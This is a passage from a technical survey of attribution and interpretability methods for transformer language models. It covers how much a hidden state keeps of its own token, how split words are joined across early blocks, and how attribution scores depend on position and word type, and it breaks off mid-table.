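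Brunner and colleagues also asked how much of a hidden state comes from its own token. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, applies the gradient norm to a hidden state instead of the model's output. It has four steps:

1. Choose the hidden state $x_j^l$ at position $j$ after block $l$.
2. For each input token $i$, find the derivative of that hidden state with respect to the token's input vector. In BERT-base this is a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns.
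3. Reduce each matrix to one number, its norm, which measures its overall size.
4. Divide each norm by the sum of the norms for all the tokens, so that the shares add up to one.

The share of token $i$ is therefore

$$c_{ij}^{\,l}=\frac{\left\|\partial x_j^l/\partial x_i^0\right\|}{\sum_k\left\|\partial x_j^l/\partial x_k^0\right\|}.$$

At the first block, Brunner and colleagues' shares are an early-only score. They call the shares contributions, but they computed them from gradient norms, so the shares measure sensitivity.

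| After block | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | none |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the first block, the median share of a position's own token was already below a third, though that token was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers. The share after the first block was similar for most parts of speech, with medians below 35%, but the special token that BERT adds at the start of each input kept over 40%. From about layer 4, nouns, verbs and adjectives kept more of their own input than determiners and prepositions did.

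The full matrices are slow to compute. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) used a modified version that takes derivatives across one layer at a time and multiplies them by the input vectors. This took about two hours for 256 short examples. All the methods they compared it with need only a forward pass, and together those took five seconds.

### Why a small share can leave identity intact

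A linear map can recover almost every token even though a token's own share is so small, because recovery requires only that the hidden state point more towards the right token than towards any other candidate. The share instead compares the token's influence with the combined influence of all the other tokens.

A simple model shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a text has 58 tokens, and their input vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the first block keeps each token's own vector and adds a little of every other one:

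$$x_j^1=x_j^0+0.04\sum_{i\neq j}x_i^0 .$$

The derivative with respect to the token's own vector is 25 times as large as the derivative with respect to any other token's vector. But there are 57 other tokens, so the token's own share is $1/(1+57\times0.04)$, or about 30%, close to what Brunner and colleagues measured. The hidden state's cosine similarity is 0.96 with its own token's vector and 0.04 with any other token's vector, so the nearest-neighbour test would succeed every time.

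The share is small because norms are never negative and so can't cancel. The lengths of the 57 small additions add up to 2.28, but the additions point in different directions, so their vector sum has a length of only about 0.30. Hidden Token Attribution uses the sum of the lengths, whereas the direction of the hidden state depends on the vector sum.

The share can also fall as a text gets longer, because the denominator gains a term for every added token. If each of the other tokens kept its weight of 0.04 in a text of 11 tokens, the own-token share would be 71%. Brunner and colleagues repeated their measurement on CoLA, a dataset of single sentences that average 11 tokens, and found only slightly larger shares, which they attribute to the shorter texts. The increase was probably small because attention weights sum to one, so each of the other tokens gets more weight when there are fewer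 of them. Length therefore matters when comparing datasets, but it seems to explain only a small part of the 30.6%.

The last-layer results show that the two measures can disagree. At 30% of positions, a token other than the position's own had the largest share, but the linear map failed to recover the position's own token at only about 7%. So the map recovered roughly a quarter of all tokens from hidden states that were more sensitive to some other token.

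### Counting the residual connection

The simple model keeps a token's own vector whole because a real block does something similar. The residual connection adds each step's result to the running vector, so the token's own vector passes through even if the attention heads copy nothing from it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, regard this as part of the explanation for Brunner and colleagues' results. Attention has a fairly small effect compared with the residual connection, so less context is mixed into the token than attention weights alone would suggest.

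Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the balance by splitting the output of the attention step into one vector for each input token. In BERT, the model adds the residual vector to the attention output and then normalises the sum. Before normalisation, the part of position $i$ that comes from token $j$ is

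$$z_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_h a_{ij}^h\,x_j W_{OV}^h+\begin{cases}x_i & \text{if } j=i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned gains. Apart from a constant term, one can apply these operations to each part separately, as long as every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum. The results, $\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}$, then add up to the normalised output without the constant. The context-mixing ratio compares the part from other tokens with the part from the token itself:

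$$r_i=\frac{\left\|\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}\right\|}{\left\|\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}\right\|+\left\|\tilde z_{i\leftarrow i}\right\|}.$$

This formula adds the vectors from other tokens before taking the length of the sum, so they can cancel. In the simple model with 58 tokens, ignoring normalisation, the ratio is $0.30/1.30$, or about 23%. For the same hidden state, the token itself therefore accounts for 77% by this measure and 30% by Hidden Token Attribution.

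According to Modarressi and colleagues, Kobayashi and colleagues found low ratios in real models, meaning that a token's own vector mainly determines the output at its position and the other tokens contribute little.

Besides cancellation, three differences help explain why this result looks so different from Brunner and colleagues' 30.6%. First, a gradient norm ignores the size of the input vector, whereas the decomposition multiplies by it. Second, the decomposition treats the attention weights as fixed, but a derivative includes a token's effect on those weights, such as the way "river" can draw attention away from "the". Third, Kobayashi and colleagues' ratio describes the attention step of a single layer, while Brunner and colleagues' share at layer 12 covers all the mixing since the input, so only the first-layer values are even roughly comparable.

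Modarressi and colleagues extended the decomposition to the block's second residual connection and second normalisation. They left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because it is nonlinear and doesn't split into one part per token. They then combined the results across layers into token scores and compared these with the length of gradient times input in versions of BERT trained for classification.

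Modarressi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about Kobayashi and colleagues' ratios. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, the rank correlation with the gradient scores was 0.73 when the decomposition included the first residual connection but no normalisation. It fell to −0.21 when they added the first normalisation, where Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis stops, and rose to 0.77 with both normalisations. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have unusually large or small gains in the same entries but with opposite effects, so they suspect that the second partly undoes the first. An analysis that stops between them could overstate some entries of the vector.

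The residual connection matters regardless of which normalisations the analysis includes. An older method assumed that a token's own vector and the attention output contribute equally. When Modarressi and colleagues replaced this assumption with ratios measured from the model, and kept everything else based on attention weights, the correlation on SST-2 rose from −0.24 to 0.19.

Their first-layer figures measure how much each token contributed to the special start token, whose final hidden state the classifier uses, rather than each token's share of its own hidden state. After one block, these scores had a correlation of −0.50 with the gradient scores when they counted only attention, −0.48 when they also included the residual connection, and −0.47 when they included both normalisations as well. So the tokens that contributed most to the start token in the first block tended to have low whole-network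 gradient scores. By layer 6, the combined scores from the full decomposition had a correlation of 0.74 with the gradient scores. However, these correlations compare two kinds of attribution score, and the gradient scores don't directly measure importance.

Researchers also disagree about whether the length of a vector is the right measure of a contribution. Suppose a token's own part is $(3,0)$ and two other tokens add $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. Scoring each token by length gives the first one $3/7$, or 43%, although the other two cancel and the output is $(3,0)$. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà instead score each part by how close it is to the output, using the sum of the absolute differences between entries, and give zero to parts that are too far away. The first token then gets 100%. If both of the other tokens add $(0,2)$, nothing cancels and both methods give the first token 43%. Ferrando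 and colleagues argue that direction matters especially in the first layers, where the parts point in many different directions, and that a few very large entries can dominate an ordinary length.

### Replacing a token with its closest substitute

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, studied a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced one input token with the vocabulary item whose embedding was closest in angle, and measured how far the embeddings and later hidden states moved.

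Across 500 reviews, the five tokens per review whose replacement moved the embeddings least were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. After these replacements, the average difference between the original and altered texts grew at every layer except the last and also became more variable. In a separate comparison, replacing a rare word moved the embeddings more than replacing a common one, perhaps because rare words have fewer close substitutes.

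Conti and colleagues conclude that the results support using early layers as proxies for explanations, but the evidence is indirect. A small change after the first block shows that the hidden states are still close to the embeddings, but the experiment didn't measure whether the replacement changed the predicted sentiment. The differences are also raw distances, so they could grow partly because the hidden states get longer. The five selected tokens are by design the easiest to replace, so they may not be typical of words that matter to a review.

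They also give an example of a harder identification test, in which the candidates are the whole vocabulary and position vectors play no part. In one review, they listed the five tokens closest to the hidden state at "ashamed". At the embeddings, these were "ashamed", "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". After the first block, the list was the same except that "proud" and "shame" had swapped places. "Ashamed" stayed first up to layer 9 but had left the list by layer 11.

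This suggests that the word itself, and not only its position, can survive the first block. But the example is one word in one review, and Conti and colleagues don't report how often the lookup succeeds. The lookup's failure in the last layers also doesn't show that the identity is gone, because Brunner and colleagues' untrained lookup got worse with depth too, while a linear map still recovered most of the tokens.

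### Decoder models

Every hidden state in BERT can draw on the whole text, but a hidden state in a decoder can draw only on its own token and the ones before it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its own share under Hidden Token Attribution would be 100% at every layer. In "The river bank was", three tokens share the attribution for the hidden state at "bank". An average share for a decoder would therefore depend on what fraction of the measured tokens came from the beginning of each text, so the 30.6% for BERT doesn't apply to decoders.

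*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) examines whether a decoder's input can be recovered exactly. It proves that, under mild assumptions about the model's parameters, two different candidates for the current token almost surely produce different hidden states at any given layer when both follow the true preceding tokens. The result applies to models that are randomly initialized and trained by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

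The proof leads to a recovery method called SIPIT. For the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model up to the chosen layer and accepts the one whose hidden state matches the observed one within a small margin. It then adds that token to the known text and repeats the search at the next position. This works because later tokens can't affect the hidden state at an earlier position. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so recovering four tokens would take at most about 200,000 comparisons. If the chosen layer is the first block, each comparison requires running only that block.

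For almost every choice of parameters, the first block of a decoder preserves a token's identity. But the proof guarantees only that the hidden states for "bank" and "shore" differ. The difference could be tiny, and rounding could erase it. SIPIT also requires the earlier tokens, whereas Brunner and colleagues' linear map receives only one hidden state.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies how to recover a text from the last layer's hidden states at all positions. It notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions for there to be exactly one correct text, but the hard part is computing that text efficiently. The hidden states can therefore fully determine a token even when it is hard to read from them.

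### Whether the model uses the identity

Recovering a token's identity from a hidden state shows that the information is there, but not that later blocks use it. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The key" or "The lock". A linear map could probably tell the hidden states at "key" and "lock" apart. But the correct verb depends only on the noun being singular, so the information that distinguishes the two words may have no effect on the model's choice.

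Because of the residual connection, information about a token tends to remain in the hidden state unless a later step overwrites it, whether or not the model uses it. The injectivity proof is stronger evidence for this because it relies on general properties of the parameters, not on what the model has learned. A model with random parameters would also preserve the identity of its input, even though its predictions would be useless.

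If the identity of "bank" can be recovered after the first block, a researcher can therefore use "bank" as a label for the hidden state at that position, but can't assume that "bank" deserves all the credit for the first-block score, because the hidden state may also contain information from "river". To find out whether the model uses a token's identity, a researcher has to change that identity inside the model, for example by replacing the hidden state at "key" with the one at "lock", and see whether the output changes.

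## What context does the first block already add?

After the first block, the hidden state at "bank" usually still identifies the word, but it also contains whatever the block has added from earlier positions. Attention in this block can copy only from raw embeddings. The feed-forward network can then respond to a combination of them, such as "river" and "bank".

In "The river bank was", the position of "was" can therefore receive the raw embeddings of "river" and "bank" in the first block. A version of "bank" that already means the side of a river doesn't exist until that block has finished, so that position can read it in the second block at the earliest.

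Predicting repeated text by looking back also takes two blocks. Suppose a text has mentioned "river bank" once and now reaches "river" again. To predict "bank" from the earlier mention, the model has to find the token that followed the first "river". First-block attention can't do this because it compares raw embeddings two at a time, and the embedding of "bank" contains no record of the token before it. With two blocks, the first copies "river" to the position of "bank", and the second looks for that copy.

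Some models can add even less context in the first block. Pythia, a family of open models, runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, so both start from the block's input. Google DeepMind points out that Pythia's first feed-forward network is in effect a second embedding table. It can't respond to a combination of words because its input doesn't yet contain information from other words.

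### Attention to nearby, related tokens

Tokenizers often split a word or name into pieces that mean little separately, such as "sap" and "iens". In detokenization, a model joins these pieces into a representation of the whole. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for the start of this process in the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model on any text.

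This is possible in the first block because the input at position $i$ is just a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$. Before attention, GPT-2 normalises this sum, which includes dividing it by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the rest of the normalisation is folded into the weights, the score that head $h$ computes before the softmax is

$$s_{ij}^h=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W_{QK}^h\,(e_j+p_j)^{\mathsf T}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b^h(e_j+p_j)^{\mathsf T}}{\sigma_j},$$

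where $b^h$ is a learned vector. The formula leaves out terms that depend only on $i$, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms.

| Vectors in the term | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| $e_i$ and $e_j$ | large for pieces that form a word or name, in some heads |
| $p_i$ and $p_j$ | wave-shaped, with high values for close positions |
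| $p_j$ alone | rises almost steadily towards the current position |
| $e_j$ alone | tends to be larger for rare tokens, in several heads |
| $e_i$ and $p_j$ | little effect on the attention weights |
| $p_i$ and $e_j$ | little effect on the attention weights |

For the first of these terms, Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 vocabulary items as possible earlier tokens. In head 7, the top two for "iens" were "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". The top three for "Jackson" were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The researchers then checked, for every current token, how well the ranking picked out the tokens that most often come just before it in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88, head 1 averaged 0.40 and head 5 averaged 0.29. Head 1 gives its highest scores to copies of the current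 token, which doesn't help to join different tokens.

The two purely positional terms together direct attention to recent tokens. At position 500, they predicted head 7's average attention on real text fairly well, but they failed for head 1, where the match between identical tokens dominates. A head like 7 therefore favours tokens that are both close and likely partners, as joining pieces requires.

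However, the weights show only where a head would attend, not whether the model then forms a representation of Peter Jackson. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a single-token word needs no joining, so something should turn the process off for such words. They leave finding that mechanism to future work.

The decomposition depends on GPT-2's design. Llama 3 has no bias terms in these layers, so the terms with $e_j$ or $p_j$ alone disappear, and its rotary encoding adds no position vector to the embedding. This leaves one comparison between $e_i$ and $e_j$, with a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. In such a model, multiplying out a sum can't separate the preference for a partner from the preference for a nearby token.

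### A summary of the last fifty tokens

Related work on the same first layer followed the scores through the softmax. The softmax exponentiates each score, so a sum of a position part and a content part becomes a product. The weight from the current position $n$ to position $j$ is approximately

$$a_{nj}\approx\frac{\pi_j\,c_j}{\sum_k \pi_k\,c_k}.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share that position $j$ would get if every token in the text were the same, and $c_j$ depends on which token is at $j$. Both also depend somewhat on the current token. The split is approximate because $\sigma_j$ depends on the token and its position together, but ignoring this typically moved only about 5% of a head's attention.

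The position factor separates the heads into groups. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens, which suits detokenization. In heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the position factor decays over about 50 tokens. Heads 1 and 5 attend to copies of the current token, and the role of head 11 is unclear. These groups don't fully match Kamoda and colleagues' ranking, in which head 6 scored 0.79 and head 4 only 0.69. Head 6 gives more weight to tokens likely to pair with the current one but spreads its attention widely, so a head can score high on that test without being useful for joining adjacent pieces.

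The six wide heads have a convenient property. Their denominator, $\sum_k\pi_kc_k$, is an average over many tokens. If a head attended equally to 50 independent tokens, the denominator would vary only about a seventh as much as a single $c_k$. Replacing it with a constant for each head makes their combined output roughly

$$\sum_j \pi_j\,u(x_j),$$

where $u(x_j)$ is a fixed vector for the token at position $j$. The six heads thus produce a weighted "bag of tokens" for recent text. It contains which words occurred and roughly how long ago, but very little about their order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" give almost the same result.

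Neurons in the first feed-forward network can use this sum to detect types of text. Each token adds to or subtracts from a neuron's input, and about 100 of the 3,072 neurons are strongly sensitive to at least one token in this way. Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth English. "Favour", "colour" and "UK" raise its input, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. For other neurons, the tokens with the largest effects don't suggest a single clear topic.

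A test of the approximation used constants from one calibration text, treated every current token as "the", and compared predicted with actual neuron activity on other texts. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious writing, the prediction followed the overall curve and mostly matched when the neuron fired, but it was off by about 0.5 in either direction at individual positions. Treating every current token as "the" was probably the largest source of error.

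A first-block hidden state in GPT-2 small can contain evidence about the topic. A passage full of "water", "boat" and "muddy" could shift the hidden state at "bank" even if no head connects "bank" with "river". This shift wouldn't by itself identify the sense of "bank", because it would also apply to many other words in the passage. The analysis of these neurons covers only GPT-2 small and doesn't establish how later blocks use them.

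### Cutting off the earlier text

A more direct way to measure the effect of context is to remove it. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) did this with Pythia 2.8B in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They ran passages from the Pile, a large training dataset, through the model in full and then cut down to the last few tokens, and compared the hidden states at the same token by cosine similarity. They first subtracted the average hidden state, because hidden states share a large component that would make any two look alike.

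After just the first block, keeping five tokens gave a much closer match to the full text than keeping only the current one, so the block had added information from the immediate neighbours. The match was still imperfect with ten tokens, so some information had also come from further back. The influence of more distant text grew gradually over roughly the first ten of the model's 32 blocks.

The original conclusion was that early layers partly specialise in local processing. A reader objected that the similarities for five and ten tokens fall in almost exactly the same layers, which doesn't suggest that some layers handle short distances and others longer ones. One of the researchers replied that both distances count as short. Either way, the first block adds context mostly from nearby tokens, with a little from elsewhere.

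The effect varied with the type of token. After one block, with ten tokens kept, punctuation was substantially less similar to its full-context version than other tokens were. Similarity was also lower for common words such as "the" and "of". It was extremely high for the remaining alphabetic tokens, which include word fragments and less common whole words.

Word fragments therefore depended less on distant text than punctuation did. They may still depend heavily on close neighbours, because the ten remaining tokens would normally include the rest of the word. The researchers suggest that the model has to combine a fragment with the rest of its word before longer-range processing is useful, whereas it can start gathering information about a clause at a comma immediately. They also suggest that some of the punctuation results may come from cutting the text, which can turn an ordinary full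 stop into an early one. Models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as a default target for attention and give it an unusually long vector.

Treating a first-block attribution score as a measure of the token's own importance is therefore riskiest for punctuation. A high score at a comma after the first block may reflect information gathered there from the preceding text.

### Joining the pieces takes more than one block

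In GPT-2, the first feed-forward network seems to strengthen the connection between pieces of a word. It can't move information between positions, but it can change how much each token contributes to the mixture that attention has already produced. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) measured each token's contribution before and after this step, using integrated gradients to divide the nonlinear part among the tokens. In the first layer of GPT-2, the pairs with the largest increases included "stud" with "ies" and "begin" with "ning". In BERT they included "soap" with "opera". These increases are changes in vector length, so they show that the tokens are mixed more strongly, but not that the model has recognised a word.

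In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested whether a model recognizes a word from its pieces. They took words that a model normally reads as one token and split them, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model joins the pieces, its hidden state at "or" should come to resemble its hidden state for "poor" as a single token. Near the end of Llama 2 7B, this similarity was 0.91 for "po" plus "or", but only 0.48 for "err" plus "or".

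To find where the model joins the pieces of a word, the researchers copied internal results from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the output of one attention step at the position of "or" moved the hidden state there towards "poor", even though the input still contained "err". Over 6,409 such pairs, the most effective attention step to copy was in the second block, and copying it closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Copying anything from the first block had no effect. First-block attention could still have moved information from the first piece to the last, but none that helped the model rebuild the word.

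In the second block, attention brings in the earlier piece of a split word, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. The attention effect was also fairly specific to split words. Copying the same attention output closed about 6% of the gap for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

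Busigin and Pinter then repeated the test on twelve models. The table gives the block after which copying the last piece's hidden state closed at least 80% of the gap. Blocks in the table are numbered from one, although Busigin and Pinter number them from zero.

| Model | Position encoding | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 3 | 6 |
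| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned vectors | 8 | 18 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned vectors | 11 | 15 |

None of the twelve models reached 80% after the first block. In GPT-2 XL, even two blocks closed only 2.3% of the gap. Kamoda and colleagues' evidence from GPT-2 small is therefore best read as showing how the model starts to gather the pieces of a word. The two GPT-2 models differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model can clearly attend to a token's likely partner long before it represents the whole word.

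Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with rotary encoding join the pieces of a word faster because a head can pick out the previous position directly, but they haven't tested this. Their method compares each split word with a single-token version of it, so it excludes rare names that the tokenizer always splits. The newest model they tested is Gemma 2, from 2024, and current frontier models may join pieces at a different speed.

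Google DeepMind researchers gave Pythia 2.8B prompts about 1,500 athletes, such as "Michael Jordan", and traced how it recalled each one's sport. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies him, so the model has to combine them. For two-token names, attention in the first two blocks roughly adds a vector for the first name to the vector for the surname, at the surname's position. A linear readout still recovers the sport poorly at this stage. The feed-forward networks in blocks three to seven then turn the combination into information about the athlete.

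The two stages were largely separate. The researchers replaced the attention outputs from the third block onward with their averages and removed the text before the name. A simple readout after the seventh block still identified the sport 85% of the time, and including more blocks raised this to 94%. Combining the tokens was nearly complete after two blocks, but recognising the person took several more. These figures cover only athletes whose sport the model could already recall correctly.

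### Scoring a name in pieces

Suppose a name has three pieces, and the model raises the logit of "basketball" by 6 only if all three are present. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for a piece that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so that

$$f=6abc.$$

Integrated gradients at the embeddings, with a baseline of zero, gives each piece

$$\int_0^1 6\alpha^2\,d\alpha=2.$$

Suppose one block joins the first two pieces at the second position, the next block joins the result with the last piece, and later blocks use only these joined versions. The revised form of layer conductance then gives the following scores.

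| Place of the score | First piece | Second piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After the first two pieces are joined | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After all three are joined | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The name contributes 6 throughout, and only the place of the credit changes. In the last row, the score over the final piece belongs to the whole name. The first piece still matters despite its score of zero, because without it the output would be 0. Credit moves less neatly in real models. Busigin and Pinter found that middle pieces pass on information from the first one, but disrupting all of them at once in five-piece words reduced the final similarity by at most 21%. Some information therefore travels directly, and several positions can keep part of the credit for a while.

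One should judge a whole name from scores at the embeddings by adding up the scores of its pieces, provided the method makes the total meaningful. Ranking individual tokens can mislead, because a one-token word with a score of 3 would rank above every piece of a name whose total is 6. Gradient times input has a further problem in this example, because it gives 6 to every piece or merged group that still matters. The total therefore falls from 18 to 12 to 6 as the pieces merge, although the name's effect on the output hasn't changed.

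Evidence from Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL suggests that just after the first block, it is usually too early to treat a score for the last token of a name as a score for the whole name. This interpretation becomes more reasonable a few blocks later in models with rotary encoding, and later still in GPT-2 XL. If "Jackson" attends strongly to "Peter" in the first block, the attention weight may only reflect that the two tokens often occur together.

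## Do the scores follow word type and position rather than meaning?

The word "bank" can get a high score because of what it means in its sentence, or because it is a noun, is fairly rare, or comes just before the word the model is predicting. Any of the last three would give "bank" much the same score in a sentence about rivers as in one about savings.

### One profile for eight texts

Rahimi and colleagues studied position in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3, using two transcribed stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts, each between 310 and 957 words long. They moved a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, and calculated the conductance of every word in the window for the predicted next token. After they removed the words at the edges of the text, every remaining word had appeared at all ten positions, so a difference between the average scores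 at two positions could not come from the vocabulary.

A layer's positional profile is its ten average scores, one for each position in the window. The scores in each window add up to one, so if all positions scored equally, each would get 0.1 and any two would get 0.2 together. In early layers, the last two positions together got about 0.3 to 0.4, and their share rose with depth. The first two got more than 0.25 in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but less than 0.15 in most layers. That is close to an ordinary share, because if the last two positions get 0.4, the other eight average 0.075 each, or 0.15 for two.

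The profiles hardly differed between texts, with an average correlation above 0.99 at every layer of every model, even when the comparison included a copy of one story with its words shuffled. Windows of 50 words gave the same patterns on the two stories. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the profiles are an intrinsic property of the architecture and do not depend on where the meaningful words are.

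### What an average over words can hide

The correlation is between averages over hundreds of words, and averaging removes most of the variation specific to a word and its context. Suppose the scores at any one position vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the ten position averages have a standard deviation of 0.07. If the scores vary independently, averaging over 900 words at each position reduces the word-to-word standard deviation to about 0.003. The position averages of two such texts would correlate at about 0.998, even though position would explain only a third of the variance in the individual scores. Meaning could explain much of the rest.

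A single large value also strongly affects a correlation over ten points. For example, two profiles might both give 0.55 to the last position and 0.05 to one other. At the remaining eight positions, one profile alternates between 0.06 and 0.04 and the other does the reverse. Their correlation is 0.993, even though they differ at all eight of those positions. This matters most in deep layers, where the last position gets most of the credit. In the final layer, conductance gives the last position all the credit by definition, so any two texts have identical profiles. Early layers have flatter profiles, so their high correlations are better evidence that the average shape is stable.

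Scrambling a text suggests that the average profile does not depend on grammatical word order. To test whether individual scores do, a researcher could compare each word's score in the original story with its score at the same position in a scrambled version. If the scores stayed nearly the same with different neighbours, they would depend mainly on word identity and position. If they changed a lot while their average stayed the same, context would matter.

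The scrambled text also can't show that the architecture causes the profile, because all four models had already been trained on ordinary text and may have learned from it that recent words are usually the most useful.

### Content words and function words

The claim about word type changed between the two versions of the paper. In the first, Rahimi and colleagues reported that early layers favour content words, such as nouns and verbs, over function words, such as determiners and prepositions, at all positions. In the revised abstract, they report that function words show more recency bias and content words more primacy bias.

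The first claim is about how much credit each type of word gets, and the revised one is about how that credit depends on the word's position in the window. Both could be true. For example, if function words scored 0.02 at the start of the window and 0.2 at the end, while content words scored 0.1 and 0.2, content words would get more credit in total, but function words' scores would depend more on being near the end. The revised pattern also makes sense linguistically. "The" is very informative just before the predicted word, because a noun or an adjective usually follows, but it is not very informative nine words back, where "river" can still indicate the topic.

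The original comparison may inflate the scores of content words, because Rahimi and colleagues score each word by adding up the scores of its tokens. Content words tend to be longer and rarer than function words, so tokenizers split them more often. Suppose a window has five content words and five function words, and three of the content words are split into two tokens each. If a method gave all 13 tokens the same score, $1/13$ or 0.077, function words would average 0.077 and content words 0.123.

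A study claiming that content words get higher scores in early layers should compare words with the same number of tokens, or at least use only single-token words. Otherwise, part of the difference may come from how the tokenizer splits words.

The first version also identified each word's "dominant layer", the layer where its score, averaged over positions, is highest. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2, dominant layers were more often early for content words and late for function words. The effect was weaker in Llama-3. This result partly follows from the normalisation. In the final layer, a word scores 1 at the last position and 0 at the other nine, so every word averages exactly 0.1. A function word that averages below 0.1 in every earlier layer will therefore have the final layer as its dominant one, which doesn't show that the model processes function words late.

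### The length of the embedding

The length of a token's embedding, $\|x_i^0\|_2$, is an extreme case of a score that depends on word type, because it is the same in every sentence apart from the effect of any position vector. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) multiplies this length by a second factor, LogAt, to get an attribution score. LogAt applies the model's output layer to the final hidden state at each position and takes the logit of the predicted class. The combined score therefore uses the whole network, but the length alone requires only a table lookup.

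The case for using length comes from work on older word vectors. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied skip-gram vectors, which a simple model learns by predicting the words that occur near each word. They defined the information gain of a word $w$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of words near $w$ and the distribution of words in the whole corpus:

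$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_{w'}p(w'\mid w)\log\frac{p(w'\mid w)}{p(w')} .$$

"The" appears near almost everything, so it scores 0.04. "Dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, scores 10.31. In the skip-gram model, a word whose vector $u_w$ equals the average vector $\bar u$ predicts roughly the corpus distribution. Moving away from the average changes the prediction, and for small movements the divergence grows with the square of the distance:

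$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)\approx(u_w-\bar u)^{\mathsf T}G\,(u_w-\bar u),$$

where $G$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors that represent the neighbouring words. Even the plain squared length of $u_w$ fitted the information gain well, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 for words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

Part of the relationship is an artefact of word frequency, so an uncorrected length partly measures how rare a word is. A word that occurs ten times has few neighbours, so their distribution will differ from the corpus distribution by chance. Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus, which destroys all real associations, and rare words still appeared to have a large information gain. Correcting the squared lengths for this bias made them better at telling proper nouns from verbs, raising the score from 0.66 to 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

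This may not apply to the input embeddings of a language model. Oyama and colleagues extend their theory to the hidden states from which a model predicts words, and find that it holds approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2, but those vectors are at the opposite end of the network from the input embeddings. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) explains that the training method determines which words get long vectors. Skip-gram training gives longer vectors to informative words, whereas another family of models gives them to frequent words.

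The evidence from transformers is similarly mixed:

- In GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of the entries in its embedding, so rare tokens tend to have larger entries.
- *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that many of GPT-2's long unembedding vectors belong to rare tokens, including "glitch tokens" that the model hardly encountered in training. GPT-2 uses the same table for its embeddings, so a long embedding may be a sign of poor training.
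- *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B early in training. With separate input and output tables, nearly all the input embeddings had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. With a shared table, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased.

Abbasi and colleagues argue that longer embeddings should contribute more because attention adds vectors together. However, Llama 2 rescales the embeddings before the first attention step, which removes most of the difference in length. Kamoda and colleagues found that normalisation also evens out the lengths in GPT-2. But they found that in head 7 of the first block, the part of the attention score that depends only on the attended token has a correlation of −0.68 with that token's frequency, so first-block attention weights can still favour rare words.

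Abbasi and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the original prediction fell, averaged over several proportions of removed tokens. A larger fall indicates better scores. They used Llama 2, fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying sentiment (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

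| Score in Llama 2 | SST-2 | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |
| Gradient norm | 0.216 | 0.419 | 0.334 |
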